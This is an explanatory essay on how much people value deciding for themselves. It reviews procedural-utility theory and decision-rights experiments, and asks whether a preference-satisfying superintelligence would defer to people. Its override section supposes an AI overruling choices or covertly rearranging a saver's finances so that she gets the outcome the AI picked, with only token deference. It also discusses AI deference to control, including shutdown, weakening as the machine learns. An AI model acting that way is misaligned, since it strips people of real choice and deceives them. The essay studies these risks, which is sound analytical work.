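# The value people place on deciding for themselves, and how a superintelligence would weigh it

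## What does it mean to prefer deciding for yourself?

People often want to make a decision themselves even when someone else would make it better. Psychologists and economists have studied this preference for decades, mostly at work, in politics, in court and in financial decisions. More recently it has come up in the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), because some researchers propose building very capable machines whose only purpose is to give people what they want, and one thing people want is to decide for themselves.

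Suppose a woman has $100,000 in savings. She can choose her own investments or leave the choice to an adviser who she admits is better at it. She expects to earn about $4,000 next year if she chooses and about $5,000 if the adviser does, but she chooses for herself.

She may want to decide for herself because she suspects that the adviser collects a commission and that the $5,000 will turn out to be less. Or she may want the practice, so that in ten years she will invest as well as he does. Both reasons give her decision right *instrumental value*, which is what holding the right is worth because it leads to better results for the holder, now or later. But she might trust the adviser completely, have no wish to learn anything, and still want to choose. The *intrinsic value* of the right is what it is worth to her beyond the results it brings.

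To separate the two, suppose the adviser would buy exactly the funds that she would buy, in the same amounts, on the same day. The outcome is then the same whoever decides. If she still prefers to choose, she has a *procedural preference*, a preference about how a result comes about, or who brings it about, apart from what the result is. In real choices the outcomes are rarely identical and people have mixed motives, so economists have had to design experiments to measure how much people will give up to keep a decision.

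### Procedural utility and its kinds

In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) ask why university teachers are often unhappy with a decision on which nobody consulted them, even when they fully agree with it. They answer that people care about how outcomes come about as well as the outcomes themselves. They define *procedural utility* as the well-being people gain from living and acting under institutionalised processes, to the extent that those processes support a positive sense of self. The reference to the self draws on a psychological theory that people have innate needs for autonomy (being the cause of one's own actions), relatedness (feeling connected to others and respected in a group) and competence (feeling capable and effective). A procedure can serve or frustrate these needs whatever result it produces.

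An economist might object that this is nothing new, because if the saver values having chosen, then having chosen is simply one of her outcomes. Frey and colleagues concede that one can call everything a person values an "outcome". They reply that economists in practice use the word for money and things like it, and so leave the rest out of their models. They compare the idea of transaction costs, the costs of arranging an exchange, which had always existed but helped economists explain more once they had a name. I think the reply is fair as far as it goes, and the objection will be useful below, since a machine that counts everything people value has no reason to leave out the value of having chosen.

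Procedural utility and procedural preference are related but different. Frey and colleagues use "utility" to mean something people feel, such as pleasure, pain or satisfaction with life. A preference is a ranking, and a person can prefer to decide for themselves without feeling any better for it. Whether people who decide for themselves are happier is a separate, empirical question.

The word "institutionalised" also limits the 2003 definition, because it fits courts, firms and parliaments better than a woman going through fund brochures at her kitchen table. Frey and colleagues accordingly list two sources of procedural utility: institutions as such and the way other people treat us. In *Beyond Outcomes*, Frey and Stutzer (2004) add a third, activities that people value in themselves.

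People have preferences about institutions, the systems a society uses to make decisions, such as a market, a vote, a hierarchy or a negotiation. Frey and colleagues describe a survey by Oberholzer and colleagues (1995) that asked 900 people how a community should decide where to put a noxious facility. Negotiation was acceptable to 79% of them, a referendum to 39% and a lottery to 32%. A price system was acceptable to 20% in one form and 4% in another.

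A person can like or dislike an activity, including the process of choosing, apart from its results. The standard example is gamblers who enjoy the bet as well as the winnings. Another is workers who enjoy the work as well as the pay.

People also respond to how others treat them and with what intentions. The main evidence Frey and colleagues cite for this is a study by Lind and colleagues (1993) of real litigants in court-ordered arbitration, in disputes over as much as $800,000. Litigants who thought the process was fair were much more likely to accept the award, and perceived fairness predicted acceptance better than the size of the award did.

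The activity of choosing is where the wish to decide for oneself most clearly belongs. Institutions belong there in part. Frey and Stutzer suggest that people may appreciate the market for the freedom of choice it gives them, and that counts; a preference for a lottery over an auction does not, because in neither case does the individual settle anything. Treatment has the weakest connection. The arbitrator, after all, set the award, though the litigants could still refuse it and go to trial, and the university teachers were asking for consultation, which is less than a decision. A very capable machine could satisfy most preferences about treatment while deciding everything itself, by listening patiently, explaining its reasons and showing no favouritism. This matters for the evidence, because fairness is, on Frey and colleagues' own account, the best-studied part of procedural utility. Much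 of what researchers know about people's love of good procedures is therefore only weak evidence that they want to decide. (The separation is not perfect. A competent adult may take being overruled as an insult, however politely it happens.)

A person can value several different things about acting for herself. *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* (2025), a review of the economic literature, distinguishes freedom from interference, the capacity to act, choosing freely, and doing the thing in person. Its example of the last is a man who enjoys mowing his lawn and would lose that pleasure if he paid a gardener, though the grass would be just as short. The saver may be the opposite, happy to let a broker place every order as long as she picks the funds. To illustrate free choice, the review borrows the economist Frank Hahn's comparison between choosing a job and being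 forced into the same job at the same pay. The review presents people's preference for choosing the job as an intuition. Few will dispute it, but it doesn't show how much people care about having the choice.

Some evidence suggests that people also want to decide for themselves when they work with AI. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers, cites research showing that restricting people's choices can lower their sense of autonomy and the meaning they find in a task, even when they perform better.

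### A machine whose only goal is to satisfy preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that the usual way of building AI is a mistake, because designers give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective whether or not it captures what they wanted. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes an alternative based on three principles. *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview with him, lists them: the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

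*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines preferences as preferences among lotteries over complete futures, where a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability attached to each. A complete future includes both the saver's bank balance at seventy and whether she or the adviser picked the funds, so the definition covers her procedural preference without any special provision.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critical survey, calls this family of views "preferentist". On these views, an AI should maximise the satisfaction of a person's preferences or, when it serves many people, of their preferences in aggregate. The survey also notes that preferences conflict, change over time, and are hard to infer from what people do. Most of these difficulties can wait, because the puzzle about deciding for yourself arises even with one person whose preferences the AI knows well.

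A *preference-satisfying superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. Nobody has built one, but this limiting case is useful because it lets us set aside the worry that the AI has some other goal.

### The argument that it would let people decide

One might expect such a machine to be a threat to self-government, since it would be better at nearly every decision. The reassuring answer goes like this:

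1. People prefer to make many decisions themselves, even where someone else would decide better.
2. A preference-satisfying superintelligence counts every human preference, including preferences about who decides.
3. So a person's wish to make a decision counts, for the system, in favour of leaving it to that person.
4. So the system will leave such decisions to people.

In the interview, Russell says people ask him whether his approach will eliminate human autonomy, and he answers that of course it will not. He argues that in the long run people do not want to become enfeebled, or so dependent on machines that they lose their own capabilities, and that a machine serving their preferences will take this into account. Sometimes it would refuse to tie your shoelaces and tell you to do it yourself, just as parents at some point stop tying a child's. He wants to avoid the future in E. M. Forster's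 story *The Machine Stops* (1909), in which machines look after everyone and hardly anyone does anything purposeful. He counts that future as a disaster alongside nuclear war. In *If We Succeed* he writes that machines may agree with us about this and "volunteer to stand back".

Tying one's laces in the shoelace example is a matter of doing something in person, like mowing the lawn, and has little to do with deciding. The person has already decided to ask for help, and the machine refuses. Parents who stop tying a child's shoes do the child good, but the parents judge when to stop. Russell's machine likewise protects human capacities but keeps for itself the judgement of when to protect them. It ranks a long-run preference (to stay capable) above a present one (to have the laces tied), so even here it weighs preferences about autonomy along with all the others.

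Russell is less confident about the machines' designers. He notes that exertion is tiring and that designers may make the machines "just a little more helpful" than the machines would otherwise be.

### Where the argument has a gap

The fourth step doesn't follow from the first three. Counting a preference means giving it some weight, but the argument doesn't specify how much.

For simplicity, suppose everything can be measured in money, and the saver loses $1,000 a year by deciding for herself. If choosing is worth $1,500 a year to her, the system satisfies her preferences best by leaving the choice to her. If it is worth $600, the system satisfies them best by choosing for her, even though it has counted her wish to decide at the full value she puts on it. A patient choosing between two treatments may want to decide as strongly as the saver does, or more strongly. But if she has a 60% chance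 of survival under the treatment she favours and 90% under the one the system would pick, her wish has far more to outweigh. A superintelligence, by definition, will often see improvements that no human adviser would, so the wish to decide will often have more to outweigh than it does with a human adviser.

The first step is also open to doubt. Some people who insist on deciding may do so because they wrongly believe they will do better. Others are glad to be rid of the choice. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025), a paper on the risks of handing decisions to AI, gives the example of dating app users who are tired of swiping through profiles and may soon have the selection made for them. The same paper describes a catch-22 for people facing a far more intelligent system, who can either let it decide and live better or keep their freedom and live considerably worse. The numbered argument leaves out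 this trade-off because it considers the wish to decide in isolation.

Russell's machines would also defer because they are unsure what people want, and human choices give them information about it. This reason applies whether or not anyone wishes to decide. He reports results showing that a machine in this position generally has reason to accept human control, including being switched off. That reason seems to weaken as the machine learns. Once it can predict which fund the saver will pick and how she will feel about the result, her choice gives it almost no information, and her say then depends on how much she wants to decide.

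### Override, real deference and token deference

Three terms describe what the system might do with a decision that a person wants to make.

An *override* is a case in which the system, rather than the person, makes the decision or determines the result. For example, the system might buy a saver's funds itself. Less obviously, it might let her buy the funds she likes but rearrange the rest of her finances so that she ends up with exactly the outcome it had chosen.

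*Real deference* means that the person's choice is final even when the system expects that its own choice would turn out much better. If the saver picks worse funds, the system may tell her they are worse, but she still gets the funds she picked.

*Token deference* means letting people decide only when little depends on their choice, or when the result would have been the same anyway. For example, a system might let an investor choose between two funds with the same prospects, or let her choose freely because it predicts she will pick what it would have picked.

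The saver can find it hard to tell the last two apart. Under either, she gets what she chooses as long as she and the system agree or the stakes are small. They differ in practice only when she wants something that the system expects to turn out much worse, and someone with sensible tastes and good luck might go for years without meeting such a case.

How much weight must a superintelligence that aims to satisfy preferences give to people's wish to decide for themselves? And would that weight lead it to defer to them in substance, or only in token ways? Answering the first question does not settle the second, because the wish could be strong enough to prevail in every minor decision and still be outweighed in every major one. Both questions assume that satisfying preferences is the right goal, which some philosophers reject. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, argues from Kant that a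 machine should respect a person's will first and promote her good second. The objection that weighing a preference is different from deferring to a person applies even to someone who accepts the goal.

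## How can a preference about who decides be written down?

According to Benz (2005), in *The Relevance of Procedural Utility for Economics*, economists usually assume that people care only about outcomes. In the standard model, a person ranks the possible outcomes, and each outcome x has a number u(x), its utility, which is higher for outcomes she ranks higher. When outcomes are uncertain, she ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is.

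This model doesn't fit the saver whose adviser would buy exactly the funds she would. The result is x whoever chooses, so to prefer choosing she would need u(x) to be greater than u(x), which is impossible. The model therefore can't represent her preference or its strength. It can account for her giving up $1,000 a year to choose for herself, but only with the wrong explanation. An economist who looks at the money alone has to conclude that she doubts the adviser's figures or has made a mistake.

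### Adding the decider

The simplest fix is to add a second argument to the utility function, making it u(x, d), where x is the payoff and d is 1 if the saver decides and 0 if the adviser does. The saver has a procedural preference for deciding if u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0) for the same x.

The *control premium* is the most she would give up to keep the decision. If the adviser would earn her x, her premium is the amount m for which

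u(x − m, 1) = u(x, 0).

Suppose her utility is u(x, d) = x + 1,500d, where x is the number of dollars earned and d is 1 if she decides and 0 if the adviser does. The adviser's $5,000 is worth 5,000 to her, and her own $4,000 is worth 5,500, so she keeps the decision. She would be indifferent if her own funds earned $3,500, so her premium is $1,500, or 30% of what the adviser would earn. Someone who only saw her turn down the adviser would learn only that the premium is at least $1,000. To find the actual figure, the observer would have to widen the gap between the adviser's earnings and hers until she switched.

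A fixed premium and a proportional one explain her original choice equally well, but they can lead to different choices when the stakes grow. Suppose her savings are ten times larger, so that she would earn $40,000 and the adviser $50,000. With a fixed premium of $1,500, she would let the adviser decide. With a premium of 30%, she would give up as much as $15,000 to decide for herself, so she would keep the decision.

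Risk complicates the comparison of payoffs. Say her own funds pay a sure $4,000, while the adviser's have an even chance of paying $10,000 or nothing. His expected payoff is still $5,000, but a cautious person may value his gamble only as much as a sure $3,800, which is called the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. She will then pick her own funds even if she doesn't care who decides, and a researcher who compared expected payoffs would wrongly infer that she places a $1,000 premium on deciding for herself. Comparing certainty equivalents avoids this error, as long as the researcher measures them in choices that don't affect who decides.

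The payoff x also has to include everything she gains as a result of deciding. If she wants to decide for the practice, the extra money that practice will earn her in ten years belongs in x. Otherwise d will include that money, and instrumental value will be mistaken for intrinsic value.

### Sen's armchair

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the general version of this repair in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), where he argued that preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. He distinguished *culmination outcomes*, which are what people end up with, from *comprehensive outcomes*, which also include how they came to have it. His example is a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host steered her into the most comfortable chair, but who won't hurry over and take it herself.

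The guest looks inconsistent if we rank only the chairs, because she wants the best one and walks past it, but she is maximising if we rank comprehensive outcomes. Russell's preferences over complete futures, described in the previous section, are preferences over comprehensive outcomes.

Unlike the saver, the guest would rather not choose for herself. For her, u(best chair, 0) is greater than u(best chair, 1), so her control premium is negative. Her motive also differs, because she dislikes looking greedy and has no particular view about authority over chairs. So d covers whatever a person likes or dislikes about being the one who chooses, which can include manners, fear of blame and the wish for control.

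Process can also matter in ways that d does not capture. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss another of Sen's cases, in which someone choosing first from a small, a middle and a large slice of cake takes the middle one. Offered only the small and middle slices, she takes the small one. She is the chooser both times, so d = 1 in both cases, but her choice between the same two slices reverses because the menu affects which slice is polite to take.

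### Two theories about menus

Economists have two well-known ways of modelling people who care about which options they have. Neither quite models the wish to decide, though both can appear to.

The first comes from Kreps (1979), *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, which considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one of them. She has a *preference for flexibility* if she ranks every set at least as high as any smaller set it contains. She may also strictly prefer two sets combined to either one alone.

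Suppose the saver must pick a broker in January but won't invest until June. She thinks she is equally likely to feel bold by then and prefer a share fund, or to feel cautious and prefer a bond fund. The fund that suits her mood will be worth 10 to her and the other kind 4. A broker who sells only one kind is worth 7 to her on average, and a broker who sells both is worth 10, because she can pick whichever suits her in June. Kreps's theorem generalises the example to anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms. Such a person ranks sets of options as if she took the value of the best option in the set for each of her possible future tastes and added these values up.

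If she knew that she would feel bold, the broker with both kinds of fund would be worth as much to her as the one with shares alone. The extra options have value only because she can't yet tell what she will want, so their value is instrumental. On this model, an adviser who could foresee her mood could buy the right fund for her in June, and she would lose nothing.

A person's later choices can partly show whether she likes having options because she is uncertain about her tastes. Ahn and Sarver's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* models her choice of a menu together with her varying choices from it, and characterises a person who correctly anticipates those later choices. Data on both stages make it possible to identify how likely she thinks each taste is and how much it would matter to her. If a saver pays for a larger menu of funds and then buys the same share fund every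 June for twenty years, uncertainty about her tastes starts to look like a poor explanation. She may have misjudged how much her tastes would vary, or she may just like having the choice.

The second theory is about liking the choice for its own sake. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ask when one set of options offers a person more freedom than another. They assume three things about the ranking:

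- Any two sets with a single option offer the same freedom, namely none.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Each axiom sounds reasonable, and together they imply that the amount of freedom in a set is the number of options in it. By the first axiom, {a} and {c} are equal in freedom. By the third, they remain equal when b is added to both, so {a, b} equals {b, c}. In the same way, {b} equals {d}, and adding c to both makes {b, c} equal to {c, d}. So {a, b} equals {c, d}, and any two pairs offer the same freedom. By the second axiom, a pair offers more freedom than a single option, and the third extends these results to sets of every size.

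Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle". It ranks ten funds that track the same share index above a choice of a share fund, a bond fund and a savings account, because ten is more than three. A fund that is certain to lose everything adds as much freedom as a good one. The third axiom is mostly responsible for these problems. Suppose a saver is offered only share fund A in one case and only a savings account in another. Neither case gives her a choice, so they tie. Now add share fund B, which is nearly identical to A, to both. She can then choose between two versions of the same thing in the first case and between shares and savings in the second, but under the axiom the two cases still tie. Later economists have proposed rankings that also take account of how good or how varied the options are.

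Even a better ranking would leave out who decides. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, a set of lecture slides on these rankings, notes that they take the set of possible options as given and so ignore "negative freedoms", meaning roughly freedom from interference by others. If the adviser decides, one could say that the saver has only one option, the fund the adviser picked. A saver in a country with only one fund also has only one option. The ranking treats the two savers as equally free, although only the first has lost a decision to somebody else. The variable d records that difference.

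### Does adding the decider make the theory empty?

If the description of an outcome can include who decides, it can include anything else. Suppose the saver keeps the decision on Monday and hands it over on Tuesday, with the same sums at stake. A theorist can write the saver's utility as u(x, d, weekday) and conclude that the saver is maximising it. A theory that can fit every choice in this way doesn't explain any of them.

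Decision theorists faced this problem long before anyone raised it about control. Some had tried to explain awkward choices between gambles by treating winning nothing with regret and winning nothing without regret as different outcomes. Howard Raiffa, one of the field's founders, complained that after such a move "no longer is zero the same as zero" (quoted in Baccelli and Mongin).

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which describing outcomes in more detail removes even a circle in someone's preferences. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.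 His preferences run in a circle, which decision theory forbids. The circle disappears if "home" is split into "home, having been a coward" and "home, not having been a coward".

This seems fair to Maurice. Filipović then introduces Herb, who cares only about the return on his shares and prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. We can remove Herb's circle in the same way, by distinguishing "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" from "Fiat when the alternative is Renault". Since this works for any circle, the rule against circles no longer forbids anything.

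Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would be such a difference, though Herb's whims presumably would not. Filipović doubts that anyone can say which differences qualify. For example, if Maurice would merely feel silly watching a mountain documentary at home after refusing to climb, it is unclear whether that is a good enough reason to count the outcomes as different.

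Under this remedy, if a preference-satisfying superintelligence judged that no rational person cares who picks the fund when the fund is the same either way, it would, oddly, treat the two futures as one and never weigh the saver's wish to choose. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects Broome's restriction for a related reason. Someone who irrationally prefers one thing to another, and will pay to get it, still prefers it, and her utility function should include that preference even if we call it irrational. That seems right for a machine whose goal is to satisfy the preferences people have.

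Schwarz accepts that expected utility theory, taken so broadly, predicts nothing about behaviour, because for any behaviour one can imagine a person whose only aim is to behave that way. Predictions come from restricting the utility function, and u(x, d) is heavily restricted, since it adds only one variable, which has two values. If a person's utility is x + 1,500d, she will always give up $1,000 to keep a decision and always refuse to give up $2,000. An experimenter can therefore measure her premium in one set of choices and use it to predict the next. This also partly meets Baccelli and Mongin's demand that a redescription should imply the puzzling choice, not merely excuse it.

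Experimenters have tested the more basic claim that people care about procedures even when the payoffs are the same. Chlaß, Güth and Miettinen (2019), in *Purely Procedural Preferences*, had pairs of people divide 200 units of money. A proposer chose between an equal split and one that gave him 20 and the responder 180. Under one procedure, the responder could reject the proposal after seeing it, leaving both with nothing. Under another, she had to accept or reject it without seeing it. Under a third, she could say whether she agreed, but her answer changed nothing. Participants played both roles, stated what they expected others to do, and then chose between procedures. Even those whose choices and expectations implied the same payoffs under both procedures were willing to pay for one of them, whereas a model in which people care only about results predicts that they would pay nothing.

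The direction of the preference gives less support to the view that people always want more say. Participants most often preferred getting one of the other two procedures for certain to a coin flip between that procedure and the one with the informed veto. Chlaß and colleagues link this partly to simplicity and efficiency, and suggest that people give up a veto when they expect it to change nothing and can still voice an opinion. So the experiment supports including the procedure in the utility function, but it doesn't show that deciding adds utility.

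Experiments can also contradict a theory of this kind. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* reports experiments in which people could get one of two options by doing nothing. If people got a fixed bonus from acting, fewer would take either option when it required no action. Fewer people did take the popular option in that case, but more took the unpopular one, so a fixed bonus for acting can't be right.

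When people seem to value deciding for themselves, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a mistaken belief. Suppose one saver expects to earn $4,000 by choosing her own funds and values making the choice at $1,500, so choosing for herself is worth $5,500 to her. Another saver doesn't care who chooses but wrongly expects to earn $5,500 on her own. Both will turn down the same advisers at the same prices, so an observer who knows only what the funds really pay will attribute the same control premium to both.

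## How much will people give up to keep a decision?

An experimenter can't tell a saver who values choosing from one who overrates her own funds without knowing what each expects an adviser to do and how each feels about risk. In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012), some participants, the principals, chose whether to keep authority or delegate it to an agent, and they often kept it when delegating would have earned them more. They may have liked having authority, but they may also have expected the agent to use it badly. In a lecture on an early version of the work, Fehr (2010) reported that people who were more averse to losses held on to authority more, so some principals may have kept it because they disliked the risk of a bad result.

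Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, designed an experiment that doesn't depend on the principal's expectations or on her attitude to risk. The figures below come from their 2013 working paper of the same title.

### The delegation game

A principal starts with the right to run a project and can keep that right or pass it to an agent. Whoever ends up with it chooses between two versions of the project, P and A, and sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. If it succeeds, P usually pays the principal more and A usually pays the agent more. Only the holder of the right pays for effort, in points that the experimenters later convert into money.

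The experimenters ask the principal for the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him take over. The agent writes down the version and the effort he would choose, and she can't see them. If his effort meets her minimum, he gets the right to decide. Otherwise she keeps it, and the choices she has written down for that case take effect.

In Game 1, the principal gets 220 points if P succeeds, 190 if A succeeds, and 100 if either fails. An effort of e costs e²/100 points. If she keeps the right, chooses P and puts in an effort of 60, which costs 36 points, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64. Her average is then 136 points, the highest any effort gives her.

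If the agent runs the project, he will presumably choose A, and she pays nothing for effort. If his effort is 40, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, so her average payoff is also 136. A principal who cared only about her average payoff would therefore set her minimum at 40.

That is her best minimum whatever she expects the agent to do. If she sets it at 50 and he has written down 45, she keeps a project worth 136 to her when his would have been worth 140.5. If she sets it at 30 and he has written down 35, she delegates and gets 131.5 instead of 136. Whether she expects a lazy agent or a keen one affects how likely she thinks she is to delegate, but her best minimum is still the point at which she would be indifferent.

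A principal who sets her minimum at 60 will hand over the project only for a gamble that averages at least 154 points, 18 more than she expects from keeping it. She may be giving up those points to keep control, but there are other possible reasons. Keeping the project is riskier, since it pays her either 184 or 64 while handing it over pays her either 190 or 100, so she may enjoy the risk. She may also want to spare the agent the 36 points that an effort of 60 would cost him.

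### Valuing the same gambles with nothing to decide

After the game, the experimenters constructed two plain gambles from each principal's choices in each of ten games and had her value them. One had the payoffs and odds she would have faced by keeping the right to decide. The other had those she would have faced if an agent had exactly met her minimum and chosen A. She saw all 20 gambles in random order and was not told where they came from. Each gamble also paid another participant what the agent would have received, so a principal who cared about the agent's earnings could take them into account too.

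For each gamble, she stated her certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of playing. A computer then drew a payment at random. If the payment was at least as large as her stated amount, she received it. Otherwise, she played the gamble. She had no reason to misstate the amount, because it affected only whether she got the payment, not its size.

Suppose she values the gamble from keeping the right at 120 points and the gamble from delegating at 140. In the game, she chose a minimum that made her indifferent between the two. With no decision at stake, she prefers the delegation gamble by 20 points. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the agent can't explain the difference, because they affect her answers in both settings. In u(x, d), d matters only in the game. So the right to decide must have been worth 20 points to her, or 16.7% of the 120.

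The method could underestimate a principal's premium, because an agent could choose P and leave her better off than in the gamble she later valued. A principal who hoped for this would set a lower minimum. In practice, participants chose the version that paid them more 97.8% of the time.

### Results from Zurich

On average, the principals valued the gambles they would accept in exchange for control 16.7% more than the gambles they faced if they kept it. The difference in expected payoffs was only 7.1%, so looking at expected payoffs alone would miss more than half of the premium. The figures probably differ because keeping control usually meant taking a riskier gamble, as in Game 1, and cautious people value riskier gambles less.

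About 83% of principals placed a positive value on the right to decide, and 16% placed a negative value on it. Random mistakes would have produced about as many negative values as positive ones. Principals who valued the right more in one game also tended to value it more in the others, which suggests a fairly stable preference.

Games 6 to 10 repeat Games 1 to 5 with every payoff and effort cost doubled. The premium in points roughly doubled too, so it stayed about the same as a share of the stakes. The previous section left open whether a saver with ten times the money would pay a fixed sum or a fixed percentage to keep choosing. These results favour a percentage, although they come from only a doubling. In a separate laboratory experiment, Meemann's *On the economic value of decision rights* found that the value people place on a decision right depends on the size of the stakes, the risk,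 and whether they face gains or losses.

Bartling and colleagues found that principals paid more for control when the agent's interests were closer to their own. They had expected the opposite, because some political scientists think power exists only where people want different things. In Games 5 and 10 the two versions of the project pay the same, so the players have nothing to disagree about except effort. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, gives the premium in these two games as 18% to 26%. She suggests fairness is part of the reason. In the other games, a principal who keeps the right to decide usually picks the version that is worse for the agent, and some people may not want to be responsible for that.

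In this experiment, people's wish to keep a decision was strongest where the agent was most loyal. This suggests that people don't keep decisions mainly to protect themselves from advisers with other goals, so the wish may not fade even with a preference-satisfying superintelligence that has no interests of its own.

Some principals may have found the indifference point hard to work out and simply asked the agent for as much effort as they would put in themselves, which could explain part of the pattern. In Game 4, where interests conflict sharply, this rule gives the right answer for someone who cares only about her average payoff, because her best effort and her best minimum are both 60. In Game 5 her best effort is 80 but her best minimum is 40, so following the rule would make her appear to place a large premium on control. She would seem to want control more when interests were aligned,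 even if she didn't care about control at all. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Bartling and colleagues found the premium consistently across all ten games. They also showed each principal the gambles that followed from her choices and let her change them.

The premium may also come partly from a mistaken belief about luck. The player who held the right could roll the dice that determined whether the project succeeded, whereas in the later valuation the participant could roll for any gamble she played. Someone who thinks she rolls better than other people would therefore want the right, and the method would count her mistake as intrinsic value. So Bartling and colleagues used a separate task to measure participants' *illusion of control*, the belief that one's own choice or action improves the odds when it doesn't. They also measured loss aversion. Even with both measures,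 they concluded that most participants valued decision rights for their own sake. This check depends on how well a short task captures the illusion, and it would have been safer to have a computer settle every gamble in both parts.

### A replication, with pairs

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment with the original instructions and software. Some of their 210 participants played the principal alone, and others played in pairs who had to agree on each choice over chat. For individuals, they found no significant differences from the original results.

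Pairs had about the same average premium as individuals, but they differed widely. Pairs who communicated well and agreed easily had a low premium, often not significantly different from zero. Pairs who argued, or were unhappy with how they made decisions, had a premium about twice that of individuals and five times that of the harmonious pairs. In the published version, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2023) describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, so it needs confirming. If it holds up, the premium isn't a fixed trait that people bring to every decision, since two people who each have some wish to decide can together pay almost nothing for it.

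### Asking people what they believe

Another way to separate the wish for control from overconfidence is to ask people for their beliefs before they choose. *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) did this with bets on quiz questions. Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of choices, compared with the 56.4% expected of people who held the same beliefs and wanted only money. The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

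The design is easiest to follow in an earlier working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012). The participants, mostly students at the University of Delaware, each previewed ten logic questions they would later answer and ten that an anonymous partner would answer. Each participant stated how likely she was to get each of her questions right, and how likely her partner was to get each of his. She then made ten choices between two bets, one paying $20 if she answered a certain question correctly and the other paying $20 if her partner answered a different one correctly. The screen showed the probabilities she had stated for both. Since each bet paid either $20 or nothing, attitudes to risk didn't matter, and anyone who cared only about money would pick the bet with the higher probability.

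Participants with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time. Based on the probabilities participants stated, they should have bet on themselves 56.3% of the time, so they were somewhat overconfident. They actually did so 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence explains about two thirds of the excess over 50%. The other third, 3.6 percentage points, comes from choices that went against participants' own stated beliefs.

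That gap is much smaller than the 8.5 points in the published paper. In the working paper, the 64.9% figure comes from a separate group of 22 people who saw the questions when they chose and never stated any probabilities. So the published paper seems to compare one group's choices with other people's beliefs, which is a less clean comparison. Owens and colleagues think the smaller gap is an underestimate, because people may feel foolish choosing a bet they have just rated as worse while both numbers are on the screen. Few people write down the odds first outside a laboratory, so the larger gap may be closer to ordinary behaviour.

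The method of eliciting beliefs could also hide some of the premium. To reward honest estimates, the experimenters based participants' payment either on whether they answered a question correctly or on a lottery with known odds, and stating a higher probability of being correct made payment for the answer more likely. A person who would rather depend on herself than on a lottery therefore has a reason to overstate her chances, which would make her wish for control look like overconfidence.

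Whether participants kept control depended a great deal on what it cost them in expected earnings. When the two stated probabilities were within ten points of each other, participants bet on themselves 65.8% of the time, compared with the 53.8% their beliefs implied. When the probabilities were more than 20 points apart, they almost always took the better bet. Most participants behaved as if they would keep control up to a certain cost and no further. That cutoff averaged between $0.62 and $1.19 of expected earnings, depending on how the researchers treated people whose ten choices didn't pin it down. Under the stricter treatment, 45 of 69 people had no premium, 18 had a positive one and 6 had a negative one.

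In the Zurich experiment, by contrast, five principals in six had a positive premium. Part of the difference comes from the measures, since Delaware's ten yes-or-no choices can miss a small premium that Zurich's stated values would reveal. The experiments also tested different preferences. In the Delaware experiment the participant picked the bet every time, and she paid to have her earnings depend on her own answer instead of her partner's. That is closer to wanting to do a task oneself than to wanting to decide whether anyone does it.

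### When the delegate is an algorithm

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) had people choose between two coloured shapes on each trial or delegate the choice to a computer. In one block, a correct pick won £10, and in another, a wrong pick lost £10. The experimenters asked participants to look for a rule, if there was one, but the results were random, so everyone was right half the time however hard they tried.

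After 120 practice trials, participants could pass each choice to an algorithm. The screen showed the algorithm's success rate and its fee, which a participant paid only if it picked correctly. The experimenters set the success rates and fees so that delegating would pay more on half the trials. The 50 participants in the analysis delegated on only about 29% of all trials. When delegating would have paid more, they kept the choice nearly half the time, and when it would have paid less, they delegated about 5% of the time.

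In the block with gains, a participant's own pick was worth £5 on average. The average participant was indifferent between choosing and delegating when the algorithm's pick was worth £8.15, so she was willing to give up £3.15 to choose for herself. A free algorithm that was right 80% of the time would have offered a pick worth £8, so she would still have narrowly preferred to choose. In the block with losses, she was willing to give up £4.18.

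Participants thought they were right about 57% of the time. Adjusted for each person's estimate of her own accuracy, the premium was £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses. The £2.50 is more than 40% of what the average participant thought her own picks were worth, compared with about 17% in Zurich. On average, participants also estimated fairly accurately how often they delegated when they should. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues infer that participants knew they were paying to keep control.

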